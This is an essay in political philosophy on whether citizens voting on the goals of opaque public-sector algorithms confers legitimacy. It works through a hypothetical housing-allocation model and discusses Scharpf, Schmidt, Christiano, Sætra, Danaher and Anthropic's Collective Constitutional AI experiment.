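# Input, throughput and output legitimacy when citizens set the goals of opaque algorithms

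## Input, throughput and output legitimacy, and algorithms steered by their goals

Input, throughput and output legitimacy are three reasons a public decision may deserve acceptance from the people it binds. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and representation, and from responsiveness to their concerns. Throughput legitimacy comes from turning that input into policy through a process that is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems well for the people governed. Political scientists developed these terms largely to judge the European Union, whose institutions make binding rules but are far removed from voters.

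The vocabulary also fits public decisions made with algorithms. Such systems are common in government. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a report that surveyed AI use across 142 US federal departments, agencies and subagencies. An elected body can vote on what such a system should achieve and still be unable to follow how it reaches a particular decision. Voters then have a say in the goal and can see the results, but they cannot follow the process in between.

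### The right to rule and the belief in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions people make within them. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whatever people think of it. An occupying army may have effective authority because people obey its orders, but that alone does not give it the right to issue them. Perceived legitimacy, the descriptive sense of the word, depends on whether people regard a decision-maker as proper and deserving of support, which surveys can measure. This sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its participants believed in it.

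Whether a government is legitimate can differ from whether people believe it is. A population may believe in a government that has deceived it, and an oppressed minority may have good reason not to believe in an order that most people accept. The political theorist David Beetham tried to connect legitimacy and belief. He argued that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of its subjects' beliefs, which takes more than their believing in it.

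Legitimacy in either sense also differs from being just or correct. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Philip Pettit also allows the reverse, that a state may be illegitimate because it imposes a perfectly just order in an inappropriate way. The distinction applies below the level of the state too, since the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* includes a local municipality among the bodies whose standing to exercise power is in question. Abiri, who uses the perceived sense, makes a similar distinction for AI. Engineers who work on "alignment" try to make a system pursue the right objectives safely, whereas legitimacy depends on who had the right to set those objectives and whether the people living under the system accept that authority.

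### Scharpf's distinction and the European dispute

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, first separated input from output legitimacy in 1970 and returned to the distinction in a 1999 book. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) argues that governments need to establish a moral duty to obey, even for people who wanted a different decision, because they make decisions that bind everyone, fund them with their members' resources and can ultimately enforce them with violence. Scharpf finds two arguments for such a duty in Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Under government *by* the people (input legitimacy), binding decisions express the preferences of those they bind, who obey because they have in effect made the rules themselves. Under government *for* the people (output legitimacy), decisions serve the common interest, and people obey because government can deal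 with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

Both arguments require more than their slogans suggest. On the input side, Scharpf thinks a majority vote can bind the minority that did not choose the result only if the majority's preferences somehow include the minority's welfare. This assumption excludes majorities that are hostile to the minority and also those that simply pursue their own interests. On the output side, government for the people must solve problems and also be unable to do certain things to individuals and minorities, so he places constitutional rights, independent courts and checks and balances under output.

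The distinction became prominent in the debate over the European Union's "democratic deficit". Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, notes that for decades hardly anyone treated the Union's legitimacy as an issue. Giandomenico Majone defended the Union as a regulator. He argued that rules promoting efficiency raise general welfare without violating significant interests, so they don't need to be put to a vote and do need protection from political interference. Andrew Moravcsik added that much of the Union's work was uncontroversial. Scharpf accepted much of this as a description of the past, but he pointed out that liberalisation had also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs, that any rule on competition produces winners and losers, and that the Union had since moved into fields such as employment and social policy, where preferences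 diverge sharply. His general principle is that the need for legitimation grows with the importance of the interests a policy may violate.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) lists the evidence cited by critics of the Union's input legitimacy: many citizens abstain in European Parliament elections, those who vote do so mainly on national issues, and there is no European government they can vote out. Simon Hix proposed more open contests between left and right in the Union's institutions. Others feared that more politics would make the Union less effective and so weaken its claim to rule, which rested on its effectiveness.

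### Schmidt's third kind

Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought both camps had overlooked what happens between input and output. Scharpf's terms came from systems theory, particularly from David Easton, who in 1965 described politics as a system that takes in citizens' demands and support and puts out decisions. Easton said little about what happened inside the system. Schmidt called that interior the "black box" of governance, and the legitimacy that depends on it throughput legitimacy. A few scholars, mostly in Germany and neighbouring countries, had used the term before her. Her first version, in a working paper with the same title as the 2013 article (Schmidt 2010), had four criteria: efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. The 2013 article changed efficiency to efficacy and made inclusiveness a separate criterion.

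Efficacy means that the rules of a process allow the people in it to reach decisions. The Union's treaty negotiations do badly on efficacy because the unanimity rule lets any one member state delay, dilute or block an agreement. Efficacy is different from good policy, since a committee can work smoothly and still adopt a terrible policy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, set efficacy aside for their own purposes because they regard it as primarily technical.

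Accountability means that decision-makers respond to what citizens have asked for and that others can hold them responsible for their decisions. It needs a specific forum for scrutiny, such as a parliament questioning commissioners. Following earlier work, Schmidt and Wood divide it into giving information, discussing that information, and possible rewards or sanctions. They classify voters' removal of a politician as input accountability, and the politician's duty to give reasons in a public forum between elections as throughput accountability. The European Central Bank explains itself to the European Parliament, but Schmidt and Wood call this accountability thin because Parliament cannot impose sanctions on the bank.

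Transparency means that citizens have access to information about the process, and that both decisions and how they are made are public. The Council of the European Union has streamed its meetings since 2006, but Schmidt notes that the president can suspend the recording and that ministers do much of the real negotiating over lunch or in the corridors. An institution can also undermine transparency by publishing so much that nobody can find anything. Transparency also differs from accountability, since the public may learn everything about a decision and there may still be no consequences.

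Inclusiveness and openness both describe how officials deal with organised groups and the public while making policy. Openness is how much opportunity people have to reach policy-makers, and inclusiveness is how broad and balanced a range of groups the policy-makers bring in. An agency that takes every call is open, but it is not inclusive if only large firms have the resources to call. The same organisation can take part in both input and throughput. Farmers, for example, provide input when they drive to Brussels to pressure their elected representatives, and take part in throughput when they testify in a committee on the details of a regulation.

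Schmidt also makes claims about how the three kinds of legitimacy affect one another, above all that bad throughput can discredit the other two, but the definitions do not depend on those claims. The definitions are ambiguous between a normative and a perceived sense of legitimacy. Schmidt presents her criteria as normative, but she defines legitimacy in general as the extent to which politics, processes and policies are both acceptable to citizens and accepted by them. Scharpf shifts in a similar way, from arguments that establish a moral duty in 1998 to the function of shared beliefs in securing compliance in 2003. So when someone reports that an institution lacks throughput legitimacy, it helps to check whether they mean that the process wrongs people or that people dislike it.

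### Opacity and ends-only control

A decision algorithm is opaque when the people it affects cannot follow how it turns data into decisions. One possible cause is secrecy, which Abiri calls "proprietary opacity" when a firm withholds its model and data as trade secrets or intellectual property. Public bodies have other reasons for secrecy. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) found that the Los Angeles housing system withholds some information from homeless clients to protect them, manage their expectations or stop them gaming the rules.

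In other cases everything is public, but the reader lacks the expertise to understand it, and a statistician could explain the system. Some models, though, combine so many variables, in ways so far from ordinary reasoning, that even a statistician cannot follow how they reach their results. Abiri groups these two cases together as "complexity opacity", because high-dimensional statistical inference resists lay and often expert understanding. The difference matters in practice because disclosure can remedy secrecy and a competent adviser can make up for a lack of expertise, but neither helps when a model is too complex for anyone to understand.

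Under ends-only control, citizens or their representatives choose a system's goals and the system alone finds the means. Government already contains something close to this. The treaty that created the European Central Bank gave it a mandate to maintain price stability, and Scharpf observes that it is better insulated from elected politicians in carrying out this mandate than any national central bank was. But the likeness is only partial. Legislators who set up independent agencies generally specify the permitted means as well as the purposes, and they can reverse an agency's choices, or end its independence, by passing an ordinary law. The people who run a central bank can also explain why they raised interest rates. When an opaque algorithm is under ends-only control, the body that set the goal can switch the system off, but it has nobody to ask why the system acted as it did.

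### A constructed case: 1,000 flats and 10,000 applicants

In a hypothetical case, a city has 1,000 flats to give away and 10,000 homeless applicants. The elected council votes to allocate the flats so as to minimise nights of homelessness, with a minimum share for each district. An opaque model allocates the flats. The council has published everything it holds, but no expert can remove the model's opacity. Over the following year, nights of homelessness fall by 20%. A refused applicant asks the council why she did not get a flat.

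The constructed city's scarcity is realistic. Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied, according to Johnston and colleagues. The city has long used a 35-question survey that scores a person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. Officials at first queued people by score, but after finding that White clients tended to score higher than others, they used the score only to test eligibility. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) sets out an alternative learned from data. It assigns people to queues for different kinds of help so as to maximise the number who leave homelessness, within budget and fairness constraints. This design is fairly easy to follow from outside because, unlike in the constructed city, people with the same data join the same queue and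 can learn their place in it.

Let *a* be the number of nights an applicant would spend homeless in the coming year without a flat, and *b* the number with one, so that a flat saves *a* − *b* nights. The council voted to minimise nights of homelessness, which means picking the 1,000 applicants with the largest total saving, subject to the district minimums. Suppose one man faces 300 nights without a flat and 180 with one, because he would probably lose the tenancy. A second man faces 150 nights without a flat and none with one. A flat would save the first man 120 nights and the second 150, so it goes to the second, although the first faces twice as many nights of homelessness without it. This goal therefore differs from helping the worst off first, which some councillors may have meant when they voted for it.

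The rule for choosing is thus quite clear, but the model's estimates of *a* and *b* are opaque. Nobody can fully check them for any one person, even afterwards, because each applicant either gets a flat or does not, so one of the two numbers always remains an estimate.

The goal seems to have strong input legitimacy because elected representatives debated it and chose it in a vote, which is more than most software procurement involves, but it is less clear how much the vote settled. The district minimum, for instance, guarantees flats but not what happens to the tenants. In Los Angeles, Black residents were 9% of the county's population and 40% of its homeless population, according to a 2018 report. They received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, but returned to homelessness more often. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a single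 policy is very unlikely to equalise both the rate at which groups receive housing and the rate at which they leave homelessness, so a council that asks only for fairness leaves the choice to whoever builds the model. A vote to "prioritise families" also leaves a choice open. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) compares two ways of putting families ahead of single adults. With a strict ranking, single adults wait until the families have their flats. With weights, both groups receive some flats from the start, and the gap between them can be much smaller. Scharpf's worry about majorities also applies, since the applicants are a minority in a city where most voters presumably have homes.

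Output legitimacy also looks strong. A 20% fall is a large effect on a problem that people cannot solve alone, and the council itself chose the measure. But the figure needs a comparison, because a mild winter or a better labour market might have produced part of the fall under any allocation rule. It also covers only the problem-solving half of output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense, and does not show whether the system violated any particular person's rights.

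The system scores most unevenly on the throughput criteria. Efficacy is high, because the model fills every flat without deadlock or delay. Openness and inclusiveness may have been good while the council was drafting its goal, if shelters, tenants' groups and homeless people all had a hearing. After the vote there is little left to consult anyone about, because the system finds the means alone. Transparency is good for the goal, the district minimums and the yearly totals, but poor for how the system gets from an applicant's file to her refusal. Councillors are accountable for the goal, since they can defend it in public and lose their seats over it, but neither they nor the model's engineers can give reasons for an individual decision.

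A survey would add a score for perceived legitimacy, which could be high or low. Residents might be pleased with the 20%, while the 9,000 people without a flat might disagree. Under Scharpf's principle, the demand for justification is high whatever the survey shows, because applicants have a great deal at stake.

Any method would have turned away nine applicants in ten, so her refusal does not in itself show that something went wrong. If the model worked as intended, the council can truthfully tell her what the goal was, who voted for it and how many flats her district received. It can add that the model predicted a flat would save fewer nights for her than for any applicant from her district who got one. If she then asks why the model predicted that, the council has no answer. The disagreement is over whether it owes her one, and whether the vote or the 20% affects that.

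## The view that choosing the goals and judging the results is enough

On one view, the council has told the refused applicant everything it owes her. Elected representatives chose the goal, the yearly totals are public, and residents who dislike either can vote for a different council. How the model works is a technical matter, and the applicant has no more right to an explanation of it than of the chemistry of her tap water.

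Few people defend ends-only control in exactly this form. Those who come closest are Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy at the University of Arizona; Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr; and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who writes on the politics of technology. They mean different things by "ends", and most of them want more than a vote on the goals and a set of results to judge.

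### Christiano's division of democratic labour

*Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (Christiano, 2012) starts from a problem that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1957. One vote almost never changes an election, so a citizen has little self-interested reason to study policy. Even public-spirited citizens have jobs and families, and keeping up with policy is full-time work. Christiano therefore gives citizens a task they can manage, choosing the basic aims of society. He argues that they are "in the driver's seat" as long as they do this. Parties offer them packages of aims, legislators bargain over the packages, and experts and officials work out how to achieve what the majority wanted.

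Christiano uses "basic aims" to mean what citizens value for its own sake and the trade-offs they accept when those values conflict. He includes side constraints, which limit what the state may do in pursuing its goals, so his "ends" already contain some rules about means. A council that votes to minimise nights of homelessness has stated one aim, but on this account it must settle more, for example how much privacy applicants must give up for a better forecast. Christiano (2019) adds in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that the choices must be definite enough to guide policy.

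Christiano draws the line between aims and means for several reasons. People come to understand their values and interests by living their lives, whereas it takes training to work out whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment. Christiano (2015) points out in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that nobody has publicly recognised expertise about which aims a society should pursue, so an official rule giving some people more power over aims would publicly favour their interests. Theories in social science can also reflect the interests of the people who produce them, but he thinks this happens much less than with choices of aims.

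This division of labour lets politicians act on theories they do not understand. A legislator may adopt an economic theory because a substantial part of the profession accepts it, even if she could not defend it against a rival theory. Christiano calls a decision process truth sensitive if it does not disregard the best available science. He thinks an "external" connection is enough for this, meaning that the decision has to fit a respectable theory but the person making it need not grasp the evidence. This part of his account helps the case for the opaque model most, because if a councillor may rely on an economist's equations that she cannot follow, it isn't obvious why she may not rely on a housing model.

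### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson separates ends from means more sharply. In his 2013 article *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* he proposes a form of government he calls futarchy. Voters elect representatives, who define a numerical measure of national welfare that can include anything the voters care about. Speculators then bet on which policies will raise the measure.

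Each proposal gets two markets, in which traders buy and sell an asset whose payment depends on how high welfare turns out to be. The organisers cancel one market's trades if the government rejects the proposal and the other's if the government adopts it. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, and the asset trades at 62 in the market for adoption and at 60 in the market for rejection. Traders then expect the proposal to add two points, and if the gap is clear enough the proposal becomes law. Hanson supports this by arguing that democracies fail largely because they do not pool information that people already have, that betting markets are the best method known for pooling it, and that it is fairly easy to tell afterwards whether a nation has become rich and happy or poor and miserable.

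A market price comes without reasons, since traders need not explain their bets and nobody can reconstruct how thousands of private beliefs produced a price of 62. Futarchy is therefore close to ends-only control by an opaque process, although anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it, which the refused applicant cannot do with the housing model. Its prices can also reflect correlation rather than causation. If traders think a government will adopt a housing programme only when the economy is strong, they will predict higher welfare given adoption even if the programme does nothing. Deciding some proposals at random would help, but it would mean sometimes ignoring the market. Futarchy also chooses general policies, so it does not settle what officials owe a particular person when they apply one.

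### What the law requires an agency to explain

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) ask the narrower question of whether machine learning is compatible with the principles of open government in United States law. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency" (what the public can see of the government's activity) from "reasoned transparency" (whether the government gives reasons for what it does). They argue that neither requires anything close to total transparency. An agency can meet the legal demand for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

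The council could do this fairly easily by stating its goal and describing the data, the training and how the model allocates flats. But the refused applicant would still not know why her own estimate was low, and the philosopher John Danaher thinks such a general rationale is not enough.

Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion covers only legality in one country, and it depends on governments using the algorithms responsibly. A practice can be lawful and still treat people badly. They also observe that human officials kept the final say in most government uses at the time. For example, algorithms pointed inspectors towards restaurants that were likely to be breaking food safety rules, but did not impose the penalties. The housing model, by contrast, is what they call outcome determinative, because its output settles what happens. They expect such uses to spread, but they also expect new techniques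 to make learning algorithms easier to explain, so they are not defending permanent opacity.

Machine-learning algorithms predict outcomes but, as Coglianese and Lehr note, do not directly support conclusions about causes. This caveat makes even their modest standard harder to meet in the housing case, because the council's goal requires a causal estimate. A model might be excellent at predicting *a*, the nights a person would spend homeless without a flat, and still be poor at estimating *a* − *b*, the nights of homelessness that a flat would save her. To explain the design adequately, the council would have to say how the developers estimated that difference. If it can't, it has not explained the design, let alone the individual refusal.

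### Sætra's magical decision box

The most direct defence of this view is Sætra's (2020) *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. Its first premise is that a society should evaluate policies by its own fundamental values, and that finding these values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that the society should then implement the policies that do best by those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra does not claim that the third premise is true of existing AI, and says that the paper is "null and void" until it is.

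To set technical doubts aside, Sætra imagines that a society has found a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. The box takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests it has outperformed human experts by a wide margin and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it arrives at its policies, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it and considers five objections: that people need politics to flourish, that government without participation lacks legitimacy, that machines are incapable of morality, that the box is not transparent, and that nobody is accountable for its decisions.

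On legitimacy, he replies that citizens would still debate the direction of society, and that a politics confined to fundamental values might be easier to understand and join than today's politics. He supports this with WeBuildAI, a project that let people help design the algorithm of a food donation service. The project increased efficiency and made the outcome seem fairer. The example is a little awkward for ends-only control, because the participants helped shape the algorithm itself instead of only choosing its goal.

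Sætra answers the transparency objection by arguing that a decision is transparent if nothing is hidden or secret, even if people find it hard to understand. By this definition the constructed city is fully transparent, since the council has published everything it holds. However, the definition does not solve the applicant's problem, because she still has no answer to her question.

Sætra also attaches conditions that go well beyond a vote on goals. People must keep democratic control of society's values. The system must be supervised for bias and unintended consequences, and there must be a backup in case it fails or people want to scale it back. He proposes a human council for machine control, and notes that the Covid-19 pandemic confounded many models that had learned from normal behaviour. He would use the box if God had made it, but companies make actual systems, often for profit, and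 he thinks those need robust supervision. He calls the defence shallow partly because it sets aside bias, discrimination, privacy and freedom, the grounds on which a refused applicant is most likely to challenge a decision.

### Ministries are opaque too

Sætra's most persuasive point is a comparison with existing government. Few people fully understand either a complex algorithm or a finance ministry. Politicians judge a new tax system by what it is supposed to achieve, without following the economists' reasoning behind it. If that is acceptable, it seems unfair to hold an algorithm to a higher standard.

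Christiano's 2019 article supports part of this view. Surveys have found for decades that between 30% and 60% of Americans get basic questions about politics wrong, and sceptics infer that democracy cannot work. Christiano replies that people do just as badly when asked what is in their food, how their machines work or what the tax law says. Yet they pursue their interests reasonably well, because they rely on cues from people who know more. Requiring people to act only on reasons they could state themselves would rule out most of modern life.

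This argument shows that not every citizen has to understand every public decision, but it doesn't fully apply to the housing model. A driver who knows nothing about engines relies on a mechanic who does. Ministries and central banks have people who understand their decisions in this way, but nobody understands how the housing model reaches its own. People can only report how well it has done so far.

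A defender can answer that a good record is the best evidence available, and that much official judgement is harder to explain than it looks. A caseworker may reject someone on a hunch and then write down a respectable reason. Sætra compares AI with existing government, and would count it as an improvement if it made government more efficient and left everything else unchanged. Whether AI meets that condition depends on what it replaces. The applicant loses little if the city previously relied on hunches. But if it used a points system like the survey in Los Angeles, staff could in principle have told her that she scored 6 and needed 8, and she loses that explanation under the new model.

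### What the housing vote supplies

Ends-only control relies on the vote for most of the legitimacy that reasons would otherwise provide. A vote provides more input legitimacy when people have an equal say, have real alternatives to choose from, deliberate well, and have the power to revise their choice.

The housing vote formally gives adult residents an equal say, since each has one vote for the council and each councillor has one vote on the goal. In practice, homeless residents may struggle to register, and politicians have less reason to court them. Christiano cites research by Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens, which found that American politicians respond much more to the preferences of affluent people than to those of others. He also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black southerners lost educational and other public resources when states disenfranchised them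 after Reconstruction, and regained many of those resources fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Votes evidently protect people's interests, but the equal say is weak for the people the decision affects most.

Whether the councillors had real alternatives depends on what officials put in front of them. Christiano's account requires a wide enough range of packages of aims. If the vendor's software offered "nights of homelessness" as its only objective, the councillors approved a goal without having chosen it. They might have preferred to house the worst off first, to house whoever had waited longest, or to hold a lottery. The model's opacity doesn't prevent such a choice, and the model may even help, because officials can run it under each goal and compare the forecasts. Suppose it predicts that nights of homelessness will fall by 20% if the city minimises them and by 14% if it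 houses the worst off first. The councillors can then debate whether the extra six percentage points justify leaving some of the worst off without a flat. This choice is clearer than those most legislatures get, although the councillors have to take the forecasts on trust.

Deliberation can also go well before the vote. Christiano thinks its purpose is to learn what people's interests are and how to advance them justly, with a fair hearing for everyone, and a council can hold such a discussion about homelessness. Deliberation becomes harder once the model is running. Suppose a shelter worker notices that women fleeing violent partners rarely get flats. In an ordinary housing office she could argue with the person applying the rules, and one of them might learn something. Here she can report the pattern, but nobody can tell her what in the women's files produces it, so they can hardly begin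 to discuss whether it is justified. Mansbridge and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, describe a political system as decoupled when good reasons that arise in one part of it fail to reach the others. Ends-only control risks this because people can raise reasons about particular cases only by complaining to the council about the totals.

The council can change the goal at its next meeting or switch the model off, but to use this power well it has to know what needs changing. Suppose that many tenants from one group lose their flats within a year. The goal may be at fault, because it counts nights and ignores whether tenants have the support they need, or the model may be overestimating how well those tenants will cope. The council would respond to these faults differently. Checks from outside the model, such as comparing the predicted and actual nights of homelessness among people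 who got flats, can show that the predictions were wrong for a group without showing why. Switching the model off may also become harder over time if the city dismisses the staff who used to do the work, which is presumably one reason Sætra insists on a backup.

So the vote gives the goal some input legitimacy, and possibly a good deal if the council considered several goals and heard from homeless people. But a defender of ends-only control still has to show that this legitimacy extends to whatever the model does in pursuit of the goal.

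### Value choices inside the means

The obvious objection is that this view does not carry over completely to algorithms, because the means contain value choices that nobody voted on. The council voted to minimise nights of homelessness without naming a period, and the model counts nights over one year. Suppose a flat would spare a woman 100 nights of homelessness in each of the next three years, or a man 140 nights in the first year and none after that. The flat should go to the man if nights are counted over one year (140 against 100), but to the woman if they are counted over three (300 against 140). Whoever set the period at one year decided between them, and probably thought of it as a technical setting.

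Somebody has to make many such choices, including whether a night on a friend's sofa counts as homelessness, how to treat applicants with missing records, and whether an error that leaves someone on the street is worse than one that gives a flat to someone who would have found a home anyway. Sætra separates technical from political decisions for the purposes of his argument, but he accepts that technical issues are political, which is why he calls it a technocracy when people delegate them to computers. He also notes that any system is bound to reflect some of its creators' values.

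Defenders can reply that all delegation involves value choices about means. Legislation is usually very abstract, as Christiano observes, and officials make many choices when they carry it out. A minister who promises to cut hospital waiting times leaves someone else to decide when a wait begins. If such choices were enough to destroy input legitimacy, hardly any law would have it.

I think the reply works for some of these choices and not for others.

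Like the definition of a hospital wait, the one-year period is a written setting, so an auditor can find it, a newspaper can report it and the council can vote on it. Other choices exist only in the way the trained model weighs hundreds of variables against each other. No engineer made these choices deliberately, and nobody can read them off the model and bring them back to the council. Human officials also have biases they are unaware of, and a model is easier to test than fifty caseworkers because a tester can change one detail in a file and run it again, but testers find only what they think to look for.

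### Faithful pursuit of the aims

On Christiano's account, the council still has to examine the process. Citizens are in charge only if the rest of the system faithfully pursues their aims, which he calls "a very big if". He treats this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want when you can't watch everything they do. In his 2012 chapter, he describes four mechanisms that can keep experts and officials faithful: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions.

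Solidarity lets people who share a background or political aims trust each other with less monitoring. A tenants' group can trust its own housing economist this way. The model has no political commitments of its own, so any such trust has to rest on the people who built it.

Overlapping understanding is a chain of people who each know part of what the next one knows. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to citizens. Some content is lost at each step, but enough survives for outsiders to notice when something is badly wrong. No one can start this chain for an opaque model, because even a statistician who can explain its design and error rate does not know why it produced a particular decision.

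Opacity weakens competition and sanctions less. The city could invite rival developers to beat the model's predictions, and opposition parties would have an incentive to publicise its failures. The city could also dismiss a contractor whose model did badly. But experts normally shame each other by pointing out errors in reasoning. With an opaque model, they could only point out errors in the results, and nobody can observe all of those.

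A defender of the model could use Christiano's external connection to argue that statisticians' approval of the model's track record is enough. His argument supports this up to a point, but he adds that experts' approval is a reliable guide only where the four mechanisms are present to a significant degree, and the model weakens at least two of them.

In his 2015 article, Christiano credits the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija with showing him that his earlier picture was unattractive, because it allowed a society to count as democratic if experts pursued the citizens' aims, even if the citizens had no idea whether they did. He now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that the system is pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence. They don't need the experts' knowledge, because the same four mechanisms can set off "alarm bells" when something goes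 wrong. In his 2019 article he calls the model of citizens as choosers of aims "incomplete" without this confidence, and adds that people need it to rethink their aims once they see what pursuing them has led to.

The yearly totals give residents some of that confidence, but they provide very little evidence about whether side constraints are met. Suppose the council had also voted that nobody should lose priority for having sought psychiatric help. Nights of homelessness could fall by 20% whether or not the model followed this rule. An auditor could remove the psychiatric record from each of 500 files and see whether the priority changed. A change would show that the model broke the rule, but finding none wouldn't prove compliance, because the model might have inferred the same thing from prescriptions or hospital visits. To check compliance, somebody has to examine how the system makes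 decisions as well as their combined results. Christiano's conditions don't imply that every applicant is entitled to an explanation, but a council that looks only at the totals doesn't meet them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic tested a small version of public goal-setting for an opaque system. It already trained its Claude language models with a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had written. During training, a model uses the principles to compare possible answers, and the developers use those comparisons to adjust its behaviour. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what principles the public would choose.

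About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography, took part through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across opinion groups, and rewrote them for training. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own, but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

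Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions. So a company can turn public input into a working model without an obvious loss of quality, although the evidence is a single experiment with small models.

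The exercise was an uneven source of input legitimacy. Participants had an equal vote, but people outside the United States had none. The agenda was unusually open because any participant could propose a principle, though the organisers decided which proposals to discard and how much agreement a principle needed. Participants deliberated little, because Polis users vote on statements without replying to each other. They also could not revise the constitution after seeing how the model behaved, or trace how a principle they had approved affected any particular answer.

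Good deliberation within a group does not by itself win the wider public's support. Mansbridge and colleagues compare two Canadian citizens' assemblies on electoral reform whose proposals went to referendums. The proposal won 58% of the vote in British Columbia and 37% in Ontario, where the press had spent less time explaining how the assembly worked. The comparison can't establish that press coverage caused the difference. Unlike Anthropic's sample, though, both assemblies at least had to put their proposals to the voters.

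The direct effect on Anthropic's products has been modest. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the experiment. In 2025 OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people from different countries on how its models should behave, compared their views with its published specification, and adopted some of the resulting suggestions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. In each case the company decided what to do with the public's views. This is closer to consultation, which Schmidt would count under throughput, than to a vote on goals. Sætra has become warier of the language around such projects. According to a summary by the University of Oslo, he wants people to resist careless talk of "democratic" AI, and thinks that those who value human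 involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it.

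## The view that an opaque process is a defect no vote can cure

Even if the hypothetical city improved its vote by hearing from every shelter, comparing five possible goals and putting the final choice to a referendum, the council still could not tell the refused applicant why the model gave her a low estimate. Some philosophers think this failure is a defect in its own right, and that more democracy at the start of the process cannot fix it.

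John Danaher defends this view in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He takes the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it for organisations in which algorithms constrain what people do, as prices do in a market and rules do in a bureaucracy. Danaher uses it as a neutral term for governance organised by computer algorithms that structure and limit how people take part. He distinguishes the hiddenness concern, that someone has collected people's data secretly and without their consent, from the opacity concern, that humans cannot understand the reasoning behind a decision. His subject is opacity. The refused applicant could have agreed to every use of her data and still have the opacity concern.

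### Estlund on rule by the knowledgeable

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. As Danaher sets it out, the case for epistocracy has four steps:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which people ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people have better knowledge of these outcomes than others.
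3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund rejects the conclusion. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), he considers two familiar democratic replies, that political claims cannot be true and that nobody knows the truth better than anyone else. He prefers to challenge the inference that those who know better should rule, asking "Who will know the knowers?" He argues that even if some people are wiser than others, nobody's wisdom is recognisable enough for all reasonable citizens to accept them as a ruler. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy, because someone can be right about what to do and still have no claim to be in charge.

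In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund applies this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Mill wrote that a person must be able to accept another's greater influence "on grounds which he can comprehend". Estlund's condition is that rulers must be able to justify their authority in terms that nobody has a qualified ground for rejecting. A ground can qualify even if it is mistaken, so a citizen may reject the pope's authority because he doubts that the pope is a moral expert, even if the pope is one. A citizen's objection that an arrangement does not make him king does not qualify. Estlund grants that education generally helps people rule wisely. But educated people may also share biases of race or class that cancel the benefit, so others can reasonably refuse to give them more votes.

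Estlund's argument applies only imperfectly to ends-only control. He is mainly worried about experts who claim to know what a society ought to do, and he says that less would follow about political authority if their expertise were only technical. A defender of the housing model can say that its expertise is only technical, since the council remains in charge and the model only calculates whom a flat would help most. The comparison with epistocracy is therefore only as strong as the case that the model settles questions of value in making that calculation.

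### From experts to algorithms

Danaher needs a broader idea of epistocracy than rule by a permanent class of wise people, and he takes one from Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012). A group may have better knowledge about only one kind of decision, for only a short time, or only when its members act together. An arrangement becomes epistocratic when people defer to it because they expect it to get better answers. A city defers in this way when it replaces its caseworkers with a model because the model predicts homelessness more accurately.

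Danaher then gives an argument of his own:

5. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
6. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do so.
7. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

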